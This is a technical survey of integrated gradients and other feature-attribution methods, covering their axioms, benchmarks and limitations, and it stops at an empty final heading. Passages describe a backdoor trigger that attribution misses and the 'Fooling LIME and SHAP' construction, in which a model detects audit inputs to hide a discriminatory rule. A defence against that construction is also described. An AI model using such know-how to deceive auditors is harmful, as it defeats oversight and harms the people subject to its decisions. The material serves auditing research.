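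With five steps, the points in the one-neuron network are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 2/5, and multiplying it by the input, 2, gives 0.8. More steps bring the result closer to 1.

| Steps m | Share of x |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.8 |
| 25 | 0.96 |
| 125 | 0.992 |

With one step, the gradient is taken only at the example itself, and the formula becomes gradient times input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), a study of how to trace a language model's outputs to its parts, still uses this older method as a comparison. The method can fail when the network's output saturates. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* (2017), a post on the blog Unofficial Google Data Science, describes a fireboat photograph that Inception scores at 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over all the pixels, accounts for only 0.000046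 of that score.

The calculation needs only a loop around the gradient function that every deep learning library provides. The code in the post is under 70 lines long and takes 50 steps by default. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) reports that the method's inventors recommend between 20 and 300 steps.

### Why the shares add up

The shares of all the features sum to the difference between the output at the example and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. To derive it, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

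g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the shares. Integrating the left-hand side gives g(1) − g(0), the total change in the output. Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

Inception's score for a black image is close to zero, so the shares of the pixels add up to nearly the whole score.

The 2016 paper requires only that F have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) that this is too weak to guarantee completeness, even for a continuous function. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so adding up its slopes gives 0 instead of 1. They prove completeness for functions whose steepness has an upper limit, provided that the gradient exists at almost every point on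 the line itself.

Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example of max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal all along the line from baseline to input, and the maximum has no gradient where they are equal, so the shares are undefined.

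Completeness also gives a way to check whether the number of steps is sufficient. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) recommends comparing the sum of the shares with F(x) − F(x′) and using more steps if the gap is large. There is no fixed threshold for a large gap, but one can compare it with the size of the output.

A small gap shows that the sum is accurate, but not that each feature has the right share. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the function x₁x₂, which goes from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). If we draw a path between these points in a square, with x₁ running across and x₂ running up, the share of x₁ is the area under the path and the share of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line gives each feature ½. A path that raises x₁ to 1 before raising x₂ gives x₁ a share of 0 and x₂ a share of 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so we need another principle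 to choose between the paths.

### Sensitivity, symmetry and the straight line

The 2017 paper stated such principles as axioms. One of them, sensitivity, rules out the failure that motivated the work. If the example and the baseline differ in a single feature and give different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero share. The plain gradient violates this in the one-neuron network at x = 2 with baseline 0. Integrated gradients satisfies it because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every unchanged feature, so by completeness the changed feature receives the whole difference in output. A companion axiom requires a share of zero for any feature that never affects the output.

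Sensitivity is a weak requirement. It applies only to pairs of inputs that differ in one feature, while a photograph differs from a black image in nearly every pixel. It also doesn't single out the straight line, since any path along which no feature's value reverses direction satisfies it.

Symmetry is the axiom meant to single out the straight line. If swapping two features never changes the output, as with x₁x₂, and the two have equal values in the example and equal values in the baseline, they must receive equal shares. In the square, a path that bends to one side of the diagonal breaks this rule because the areas above and below the path differ. A path that bends first one way and then the other might leave the areas equal. The shares would still be unequal for another symmetric function that is flat except where the path makes its first bend, so only the diagonal gives equal shares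 for every symmetric function.

Lerma and Lucas proved this carefully and found a gap in the conclusion the 2017 paper drew from it. The axiom applies only when the two features are equal at the start of the path and equal at the end, so a method can take a curved path to an input such as (1, 3) without violating it. They constructed such a method, though they saw no reason to use it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap by adding an axiom about units, which requires, for example, that changing a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius leave its share unchanged. This axiom allows every feature to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Since all the features then start at 0 and end at 1, symmetry forces them to rise together along the diagonal, and undoing the rescaling turns that diagonal into the straight line from x′ to x. The axiom is natural for a table that mixes temperatures with incomes,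 but less compelling for an image, because it allows a separate unit for each pixel even though brightness has the same scale everywhere.

The 2017 paper also claimed, by analogy with a theorem about sharing costs, that only path methods satisfy a group of its axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the theorem applies to costs that never fall when demand rises, whereas a network's output can fall as a feature increases. They show that the claim is false as stated but becomes true with one more axiom, which requires that no share be negative if no feature can lower the output on its way from the baseline to the example. Even then, the axioms allow averages over several paths as well as single paths. The mathematics therefore supports the straight line as a simple and well-behaved choice, but only with more assumptions than the 2017 paper listed. Later impossibility theorems bear on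 the separate question of whether axioms of this kind guarantee a useful answer.

None of these axioms determines the baseline, and the shares can depend heavily on it. Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a black pixel always receives a share of zero when the baseline is black. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a killer whale whose black parts get no credit for the label "killer whale". The effect could be worse in medical data, where a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but would receive no share of a patient's predicted risk if the baseline were all zeros.

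### Comparison with Shapley–Shubik

The main alternative to integrated gradients from cost-sharing theory is the Shapley–Shubik method. It starts at the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each switch. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes for each feature. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the machine-learning version Baseline Shapley. Unlike integrated gradients, it uses only each feature's baseline and actual values, never an intermediate value such as a half-bright pixel.

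The two methods can disagree on simple functions. Take min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The straight line between them consists of points (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller. The gradient is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and integrated gradients assigns them credits of 1 and 0. In Shapley–Shubik, switching x₁ first leaves the output at min(1, 0) = 0, and switching x₂ then raises it to 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the other order, x₁ gets all the credit. Averaging the two orders gives each input ½.

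The table also includes the maximum of the same two numbers and a simpler test that removes each feature on its own and measures how far the output falls.

| Method | Shares of x₁ and x₂ in min(1, 3) = 1 | Shares of x₁ and x₂ in max(1, 3) = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each feature on its own | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Shapley–Shubik | ½ and ½ | ½ and 2½ |
| Integrated gradients | 1 and 0 | 0 and 3 |

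Removing features one at a time counts the minimum twice and leaves part of the maximum unexplained. Sundararajan and colleagues warned of this problem, which arises whenever features work together or substitute for each other. The other two methods always give the correct total.

Integrated gradients gives x₂ a share of 0 in the minimum, even though setting x₂ to zero would make the output zero. This share makes sense if we want to know which feature was limiting the output as both rose in proportion, but it would mislead someone who read it as "x₂ doesn't matter". Shapley–Shubik avoids that mistake, but it has to evaluate inputs such as (1, 0), in which one feature is fully present and the other absent.

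Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider integrated gradients fairer than Shapley–Shubik for the function x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2) with a baseline of zeros. Shapley–Shubik credits both features equally, while integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, in proportion to its exponent. But here too, setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, so the choice of method again depends on what one wants to know.

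An exact Shapley–Shubik calculation is impractical for large inputs because it needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, which means 2ⁿ combinations for n features. Inception takes 150,528 input numbers, so one has to approximate. Integrated gradients needs a few dozen to a few hundred gradients, regardless of the number of features. But it works only where gradients exist, so unlike Shapley–Shubik, it cannot handle models made of decision trees.

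### The tests on images

Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient at the image, using the Inception network. They left out more elaborate methods such as DeepLift, saying they were interested in techniques that are easy to implement.

In the first test, they ranked the pixels in each of 150 random images by importance and blacked out the top 5,000 in each, about a tenth of the image, in 50 steps of 100. At each step they computed the average fall in the top class's score up to that point. The score fell further when they ranked the pixels by integrated gradients than when they ranked them by the plain gradient.

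They cautioned that images with thousands of blacked-out pixels often look unnatural, so unfamiliarity alone might have lowered the score.

Later work suggests a second problem with the 2016 test, because blacking out pixels may have favoured integrated gradients. Suppose a model computes x₁ + 3x₂ and the input is (0.9, 0.1). The plain gradient ranks x₂ first, by 3 to 1. Integrated gradients with a black baseline ranks x₁ first, by 0.9 to 0.3. Blacking out x₁ lowers the output by 0.9 and blacking out x₂ lowers it by only 0.3, which matches the integrated gradients ranking. Adding 0.1 to each pixel in turn raises the output by 0.1 for x₁ and 0.3 for x₂, which matches the plain gradient ranking. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove that for linear models in general, replacing pixels with zero favours integrated gradients and adding random noise favours the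 plain gradient. They also ranked more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images with ResNet50, another image classifier, and the ranking depended strongly on what replaced the removed pixels. The 2016 test scored both methods by blacking out pixels, but only integrated gradients measures from black, so some of the advantage it found may come from that match.

The second test avoided this problem by using boxes that people had drawn around the objects in ImageNet photographs. Sundararajan and colleagues randomly chose 100 images in which the boxes covered less than two thirds of the picture and blacking out the boxed part greatly lowered the score. They measured the percentage of the total attribution that fell inside the boxes. On 82 of the 100 images, this percentage was higher for integrated gradients than for the plain gradient, and the average difference between the two percentages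 was 8.4%.

The boxes are an imperfect standard too, because an object's surroundings can help identify it. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also highlighted the leaf. Inception may well have used the leaf as evidence. If so, a method that ignored the leaf would have scored better on this test but described the network less accurately.

In the end, the researchers relied heavily on "eyeballing" the pictures. They judged that integrated gradients mostly beat the plain gradient, but conceded that this was subjective and open to cherry-picking. They still considered it the right measure of usefulness, since people have to look at the results when they search for faults in a network. However, a picture highlighting the camera looks right to a person whether or not the network used the camera.

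They also looked at Inception's mistakes. In one photograph of two objects, Inception named one and the official label named the other. Integrated gradients highlighted the matching object for each label, so they suspected that Inception had recognised both but ranked them in the wrong order. In another photograph, Inception mistook a cricket for a mantis. The highlighted pixels were much the same for both labels and lay on the cricket, which suggested a more serious fault in how the network recognised a mantis. They did not test either diagnosis further. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post suggests a possible fix for such cases: training the network on the misleading images as examples of what does not belong to the class.

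### A design fault in a molecule network

The most convincing result of 2016 came from chemistry, where Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict whether a molecule will act on a given target, such as a protein. These networks take a list of features for each atom and each pair of atoms, and the baseline sets every feature to zero. The score saturated here too, but only in the last tenth of the path from the baseline to the molecule.

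For one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs contributed −3%. By completeness, the atoms themselves must account for the remaining 57%. Sundararajan and colleagues showed the attributions for 100 active molecules to a few chemists, who immediately spotted familiar structures such as aromatic rings. This evidence is encouraging but informal, because the chemists had no competing attributions to choose from.

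In a second network, W1N2, several carbon atoms in the same molecule received exactly the same share, 0.0043, although they had different neighbours. One was bonded to an oxygen atom, for example, and another was not. A network that took account of an atom's surroundings should have distinguished between them.

The cause was W1N2's design, which has only one convolution layer, the kind of layer that combines information about an atom with information about the atoms around it. One layer isn't enough to mix the two fully, so all atoms of the same type with the same number of bonds of each kind contributed identically, whatever was at the other end of those bonds. Networks with two or more convolution layers did not have this fault.

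W1N2 still predicted well, so its accuracy did not reveal the fault. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that an atom's type and its surroundings are so closely correlated that the network could predict well without the missing information. If so, a much simpler model that only counted atoms might have done as well.

The equal shares led to suspicion of a specific fault, without anyone having to judge whether a picture looked plausible. Examining how the network was built confirmed and explained the fault, but the method was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

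### Words that receive more than the whole score

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an LSTM, a network that processes a sentence one word at a time, trained to predict the next word. They scaled the embeddings of the preceding words towards zero, as they had darkened the pixels of an image. In all 20 passages from a standard collection of text, the score of the next word had levelled off by the time the embeddings of the ten preceding words reached full strength.

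One sentence began "the shareholders claimed more", and the network gave the next word, "than", a probability of 0.5307.

| Word | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |
| Total | 0.5322 | 0.0031 |

Integrated gradients gives the largest share to "more", which fits English usage, where "than" often follows "more". The plain gradient for "more" is slightly negative. By completeness, the exact total cannot exceed 0.5307, because the probability at the baseline cannot be below zero. The shares add up to 0.0015 more than that because a sum replaces the integral.

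The share of "more" is larger than the whole probability because "the" and "shareholders" have negative shares. As all four words grew together from zero to full strength, the gradients for those two mostly pointed towards a lower score for "than". Deleting "more" can't lower the probability by 0.66, because the probability is only 0.53. The shares divide up the change along one particular path, so measuring the effect of deleting "more" requires running the sentence without it.

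In the other example, the network had to predict the second "ual" in a sentence about trading in the UAL group, and gave it a probability of only 0.0062. Integrated gradients attributed 0.0042 of this to the first "ual" and 0.0020 to "after", while the plain gradients were tiny and similar for several words.

Sundararajan and colleagues point out a limitation that affects all these results. When two features usually occur together, training may put the weight on either one or split it between them. The attributions reflect the division the network learned, which may not make sense to a person.

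Researchers still use the method on much larger language models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) applies it, with 50 steps, to find which words in a prompt lead Phi-3 models to classify the prompt as a test instead of real use. Researchers have also extended the method from inputs to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a version called conductance, which keeps the same path from baseline to input but counts only the part of the gradient that passes through a chosen neuron. Several newer versions vary the activations instead of the input, and these are not guaranteed to satisfy the original axioms.

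The baseline is harder to choose for words than for pixels. Earlier implementations used an embedding of zeros or of a padding token, which only fills empty space. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that the network never learned to treat either one as missing information, and instead uses a model trained to fill in hidden words. Its training included a marker for hidden words, so the marker represents missing information to that model. Models trained only to predict the next word have no comparable marker.

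## Whether the varied inputs set off the workings that matter

Premise 2 of the 2016 argument is that varied inputs set off the internal workings that matter for the example under study. Sundararajan and colleagues offer one speculative reason to think scaled inputs do this. Their networks consist largely of ReLUs, and various neurons switch on as the input grows from a suitable baseline to full strength. Scaling should therefore do "a somewhat thorough job" of exploring the events that contribute to the prediction. They think much the same holds for operations such as the softmax, which respond gradually instead of switching on.

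### Which neurons switch on

In the first layer, we can check exactly which neurons scaling activates. Along the straight line from the baseline to the example, the sum inside each neuron's ReLU changes at a constant rate, so it always lies between its values at the two ends. A neuron whose sum is negative at both ends therefore never fires, and scaling activates the first-layer neurons that are active at the baseline or at the example, and no others. In later layers, the sums can rise and fall along the line, so some neurons that are inactive at both ends may fire in between, but the relevant ones are not guaranteed to.

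The conjecture is thus correct for the first-layer neurons that the example activates. Running the example once would also activate them, but scaling it lets us see them before the output flattens, while their gradients are still large.

The measurements of Inception's layers are consistent with this. In the late layer described earlier, the activations barely change once the brightness passes 60%, so the brighter copies cause little new activity. Neurons that were silent at 60% could still supply up to 14% of the length of the final pattern, because a cosine distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. The measurement also compares darkened copies only with the full-brightness image, so it cannot detect neurons that stay silent for both.

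### A neuron that scaling never reaches

A small network shows what can go wrong:

F(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5)

Let the example be (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The scaled inputs are (α, α), for which the sum inside the ReLU is −α − 0.5. This is negative for every α from 0 to 1, so the ReLU outputs 0 and F equals α. Integrated gradients therefore gives x₁ a share of 1 and x₂ a share of 0. These shares add up to the output, so they pass the completeness check. The sensitivity axiom doesn't apply, because both features differ from the baseline. Yet setting x₂ to 0 makes the sum inside the ReLU 0.5 and raises the output from 1 to 1.5. An investigator who relied on scaling would wrongly conclude that x₂ has no effect.

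Whether this counts against premise 2 depends on whether the silent neuron is part of the computation on this example. Arguably it isn't. Deleting it would leave the output unchanged at (1, 1) and at every scaled copy, so we can explain the rise from 0 to 1 without it. But the neuron is silent because x₂ is present. If F is a credit score and the ReLU term is a bonus that missed payments cancel, an applicant who asks about the score will want to hear about the missed payments. The principle that Sundararajan and colleagues kept in 2017, that people assign blame by considering what would have happened without a cause, also supports counting the neuron.

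Only some silent neurons should count, since a large network has many of them for any input. Inception's dog detectors, for example, are presumably silent for the camera photograph. One workable rule is to count a silent neuron if removing something from the example would make it fire. Removing x₂ does this in the small network, so the neuron there matters by this rule, and scaling misses it. Removing parts of the camera is unlikely to make a dog detector fire.

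A hidden trigger is a related case. Suppose someone trained a classifier to answer "camera" whenever a small yellow square appears in the corner of a picture. If a photograph has no such square, darkening it or blacking out parts of it won't add one, so the neurons that detect the square stay inactive for all the varied inputs. This doesn't undermine the explanation of that photograph, because the square played no part in the classifier's answer. But an investigator would be wrong to conclude from many such photographs that the network relies only on the objects in them. To find the trigger, the investigator has to add something to the photograph and needs some idea of what to add.

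### Where the output has stopped changing

Scaling can also set off the right neurons and still give a poor summary if too much weight goes to the wrong part of the line. Integrated gradients was appealing because it was expected to pick up the gradients where the output changes, with the flat stretch near the full image mattering little. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. For each photograph, they found the point on the line where the raw score of the labelled class had completed 90% of its change, then calculated the shares separately for the stretches before and after it.

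By completeness, the shares from the later stretch add up to only 10% of the total. Each share can still be large, because positive and negative shares cancel in the sum. Suppose two pixels receive 0.5 and 0.4 from the early stretch, and 1.1 and −1.0 from the later one. The stretches sum to 0.9 and 0.1, but the later shares dominate each pixel's total. Miglani and colleagues measured this dominance with the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared shares. In the two-pixel example, the later norm is 2.3 times the earlier one.

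| Network | Average α at which 90% of the change is complete | Norm of later shares divided by norm of earlier shares | Faithfulness score, early stretch only | Faithfulness score, whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.284 | 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.171 | 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.142 | 0.128 |

In all three networks, the flat stretch contributed more than the stretch in which the network's score rose. Dropping the flat stretch made the shares less sensitive to small amounts of noise in the image and improved their faithfulness score every time. The faithfulness score compares the effect of removing the highest-ranked pixels first with that of removing the lowest-ranked first, and a larger gap is better. This test creates unnatural images, as the 2016 test did, but the early and late shares use the same baseline, so the choice of replacement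 value doesn't obviously favour either.

These results are for raw scores, whereas the 2016 pictures used the softmax. With the softmax, the main term of the gradient is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the score of the class. For the camera photograph at full brightness, this factor is 0.9938 × 0.0062, or about 0.006, so the flat stretch contributes almost nothing. The factor shrinks the gradient much less for a photograph that the network classifies with less certainty.

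In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) multiply each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point, instead of cutting the line at a threshold. On ImageNet their method scored better than both integrated gradients and Miglani and colleagues' version. They write that it satisfies the same axioms as integrated gradients, but completeness, the requirement that the shares add up to the change in output, fails even in the one-neuron network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises by 1, but the method gives x a share of 2. The shares can still rank the features.

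### Families that reach further

Cutting or reweighting the line of inputs cannot activate a neuron that is silent at every point on it. Activating that neuron requires inputs off the line, which several older and newer methods supply.

Occlusion removes one feature, or one patch of an image, at a time. It needs one extra run per feature and immediately finds the effect of x₂ in the small network. But it underestimates the importance of features that can substitute for each other, as in the earlier example of the maximum. Two sentences in a prompt can also be substitutes.

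Shapley–Shubik avoids this, but it needs so many combinations of features that practical tools such as SHAP use a random sample of them. If a neuron fires only when ten particular features are all absent, and each feature is absent half the time, about one sampled combination in 1,024 will make it fire.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, makes random neighbours of the example and fits a simple model g to the network's outputs for them. For tabular data it adds random noise to every feature. It then chooses g, usually a linear function, to make

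Σ π(x′) · [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

as small as possible. Here f is the network, π gives more weight to neighbours x′ that lie close to the example, and Ω penalises complicated models. The coefficients of g are the explanation. In the small network, noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes the silent neuron fire for about a quarter of the neighbours.

| Family of varied inputs | Inputs made from (1, 1) | Result for x₁ and x₂ |
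|---|---|---|
| Scaling, with integrated gradients | (α, α) | 1 and 0 |
| Occlusion | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 and −0.5 |
| Shapley–Shubik | all four combinations of 0 and 1 | 1.25 and −0.25 |
| LIME, with equal weights and no penalty | (1, 1) plus random noise | 1.25 and −0.5 |

Every family except scaling detects that x₂ lowers the output, though they give different estimates of how much. LIME's figures are slopes averaged over the neighbourhood, so they would change with the size of the noise.

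Such disagreements are common in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and want researchers to report the reference input, the path and the distribution of varied inputs with every result.

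Sundararajan and colleagues saw LIME as similar to their own approach, since both query the network around one example. They objected that LIME's inputs were somewhat arbitrary, which made it more urgent to ask whether the explanation was faithful. The objection is partly valid, but scaling is also a choice, and in the small network LIME's inputs reveal what scaling misses.

### Inputs unlike the training data

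The wider families cover more inputs, but some of those inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data. Scaling has this problem to varying degrees. A darkened photograph resembles one taken in poor light, and Sundararajan and colleagues presume that Inception's training set contained some photographs like that. But halving a word's embedding usually gives a vector that isn't the embedding of any word, and no real atom is half carbon.

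For the molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the network can process the numbers and that the inputs shouldn't be spurious for it, because every scaled entry stays between 0 and 1. Neither point shows that the network's response to a half-scaled molecule is related to its response to real molecules.

The functions x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ show why. Each variable is 1 if a particular chemical feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The functions agree whenever both variables are 0 or 1, so no data from real molecules, including a training set, can distinguish them. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives shares of ½ and ½ for x₁x₂ but ⅔ and ⅓ for x₁²x₂. The difference comes entirely from inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), on which training puts no direct constraint. Shapley–Shubik gives ½ and ½ for both functions because it uses only zeros and ones. But some of its combinations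 may describe molecules that cannot exist, such as one with a bond but no atoms to join.

Tests that black out pixels have the same difficulty, as Sundararajan and colleagues warned about their own test. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar images. They replaced a fixed percentage of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained new networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy. Because the new networks had seen altered images in training, any loss of accuracy should come from lost information.

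The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random. Networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, but the original network could not use it. This is strong evidence that a fall in the score after heavy deletion is a poor guide to which pixels mattered.

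Hooker and colleagues then removed the pixels that various methods ranked highest. If a method had found the important pixels, removing them should have lowered the retrained network's accuracy more than removing random pixels did. For the plain gradient and integrated gradients, accuracy fell less than with random removal on all three image collections. Two methods that use noisy copies of the image, one averaging the squared gradients and the other taking their variance, did far better than random. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) applied the test to smaller images and also found that integrated gradients did poorly, despite the axioms it satisfies.

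### What retraining measures

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is a different network. It can learn to use pixels that the original ignored. They argue that a large fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the original network used the removed pixels, and that testing several levels of removal should expose redundant features.

A check that Hooker and colleagues ran on artificial data suggests a deeper problem with retraining. They generated examples with 16 features. Only four carried information about the answer, and all 16 shared a disturbance. They treated ranking the 12 uninformative features first as the worst possible ranking. When they removed those 12 without retraining, the model's performance fell quickly, which they regard as a false alarm. But a linear model fitted to such data can use the uninformative features to subtract the disturbance from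 the informative ones, and removing the uninformative features leaves the disturbance in place. The original model therefore did depend on them, even though a model could learn the answer without them. Retraining measures the information in the data, so it can miss how the network uses that information, which an explanation of the example under study has to describe.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness. They blurred the importance maps of several methods before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the map's result on the retraining test in 76 of 81 comparisons. Maps appear to score better when the removed pixels form connected regions. On photographs of birds, accuracy after retraining was 62% when 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but 5% when one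 random rectangle of the same area was removed, although neither choice of pixels used any knowledge of the network.

This weakens the case for the winning methods, which seemed to remove whole objects. It doesn't explain why integrated gradients lost to random pixels, since random pixels are scattered too. A possible reason, which Song and colleagues credit to earlier work by Rong and others, is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If a method correctly picks out the pixels on a bird, removing them may leave a bird-shaped hole, from which a retrained network can recognise the bird. A modified test designed to reduce such leaks of information also rewarded blurring, in 78 of 81 comparisons. So the poor result of integrated gradients is a reason to doubt its pixel rankings, but it isn't proof that they misdescribe the original network.

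### Networks that treat artificial inputs differently

A network may also respond to artificial inputs in a way that has no connection with its handling of real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built models like this on purpose. They imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and expects a regulator to inspect it with LIME or SHAP. One of their data sets, COMPAS, describes 6,172 defendants in Florida and labels each as a high or low risk for reoffending. The model has three parts:

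- a biased rule f, which predicts high risk for African-American defendants and low risk for everyone else;
- a harmless rule ψ, which uses a made-up feature unrelated to race;
- a detector, trained to distinguish real records from the artificial ones that LIME or SHAP produces.

The combined model applies the biased rule f to records that look real and ψ to the rest. Against LIME, it matched the biased rule on every real record in the test set, while LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every defendant. SHAP was harder to fool. It no longer ranked race first for 84% of defendants, and the combined model matched the biased rule on 91% of real records.

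Premise 2 fails completely here. The varied inputs set off ψ, which plays no part in real decisions, and don't set off f. Slack and colleagues had to engineer this failure, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces anything similar. It does show that correct behaviour on real inputs doesn't limit what a model does with artificial ones.

The deception depends on how easily a detector can recognise the artificial inputs. *SHLIME* (2025) also found that the neighbours LIME generates for COMPAS records are clearly distinguishable from the real data. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, repeated the attack on three data sets. Their detector was 99% accurate on LIME's inputs and 71% to 85% accurate on SHAP's, compared with 50% for guessing. SHAP replaces some features with typical values and leaves the others unchanged, so its inputs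 stay closer to real records.

Carmichael and Scheirer also propose a defence. For each varied input, an auditor finds the most similar real records and checks whether the model treats them the same way. The auditor then replaces any varied input that gets an abnormal answer. In their experiments, this defence exposed every deceptive model and largely restored the correct explanations. The margin was small for LIME, however. On their scale of abnormality, the deceptive models scored 0.12 or more and an honest model reached 0.11, so even an honest model may respond abnormally to LIME's inputs.

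A filter that removes surprising answers might discard correct ones, such as the answer the small network gives when x₂ is set to 0. A simpler check is to change only one thing in a real record, such as a defendant's race. The result still looks much like a real record, so the detector will probably classify it as real and the prediction will flip. The deception is also fitted to one family of inputs. Slack and colleagues found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, which is a good reason to use more than one family.

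### More natural replacements

If artificial inputs are the problem, one remedy is to replace removed features with realistic content. Sarpong and Commey describe two ways to remove a feature. The marginal method draws a replacement from the data without regard to the other features, while the conditional method draws one that fits the remaining features, so the result looks natural. The two methods are equivalent when the features are independent.

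When input features are correlated, using only natural inputs can mislead. Suppose a network computes F = x₁ and ignores x₂, but in the data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally common. At (1, 1), Shapley values with marginal replacement correctly give 0.5 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. With conditional replacement, each receives 0.25 because x₂ reveals the value of x₁. The explanation then mixes the network's workings with a fact about the data. To get the correct answer, the marginal method has to query inputs such as (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

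Realistic infilling of images has a similar drawback. If a generative model replaces a bird's head with another plausible head, the score will hardly change, and the head will seem not to matter. Faults in the generative model can also distort the result.

The corresponding choices for integrated gradients are the baseline and the path. In the small network, replacing the baseline (0, 0) with (1, 0) gives x₂ a share of −0.5, because the line now starts where the previously silent neuron is active. Averaging over several baselines therefore reaches more neurons. Expected Gradients does this with baselines drawn from the training data. Both ends of each line are then real examples, although the points between two photographs look like double exposures. Blur Integrated Gradients instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, so the intermediate images look like out-of-focus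 photographs.

### Curved paths

Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, replace the straight line with a path that avoids steep gradients where possible. They trained a small network to separate two crescents of points, and found that some straight lines ran for a long way through the steep region at the boundary between the classes. As a result, points that the network treated alike received very different shares, with large positive and negative values that cancelled out. Curved paths removed most of this variation. On photographs, blacking out the pixels ranked highest by the new method lowered the network's confidence more than blacking out those ranked highest by competing methods.

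They justify the method with a new axiom, which requires the absolute values of the shares to add up to the absolute change in output. They claim to prove that a path satisfies it exactly when it is the shortest under their measure of steepness. But for F = 2x₁ − x₂, every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives shares of 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, while the output changes by only 1. The axiom treats all cancellation as an error, but here increasing x₂ does lower the output. Avoiding steep regions doesn't help with silent neurons either. In the earlier network the gradient is steeper where the ReLU fires, so avoiding steepness does not steer the path there.

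In *FRInGe*, Martino and Tschiatschek (2026) replace the arbitrary choice of a baseline, such as a black image, with a condition on the output. They change the original image step by step until the network gives every class as nearly the same probability as possible, which they define as having no information. The path follows the shortest route from the network's original probabilities to equal ones, and they compute attributions from the gradients along it. The condition on the output doesn't make the intermediate images natural. The method altered them in speckles, so Martino and Tschiatschek added a penalty on rough changes.

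Martino and Tschiatschek compared the method with ten others on six ImageNet networks. On five of the six, its attribution sizes best matched the rise in the network's confidence as pixels were restored. On the more common tests, which use only the ranking of pixels, Blur Integrated Gradients did best of the ten older methods. They suspect this is partly because those tests remove pixels by blurring them, as Blur Integrated Gradients does.

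## What a network's responses can and cannot show about its internals

Premise 3 of the 2016 argument is that a network's responses to the varied inputs together summarise what it does with the example under study. "What it does" can refer to behaviour near the example, credit for the score, or mechanism. An investigator who has varied the camera photograph might conclude, respectively, that darkening the lens slightly would lower the score, that the pixels on the camera account for most of the score, or that the network detects a round lens and then combines it with the outline of the body. Sundararajan and colleagues made claims of all three kinds in 2016. The responses are direct evidence only of the network's behaviour at the inputs tested.

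### Two networks with one function

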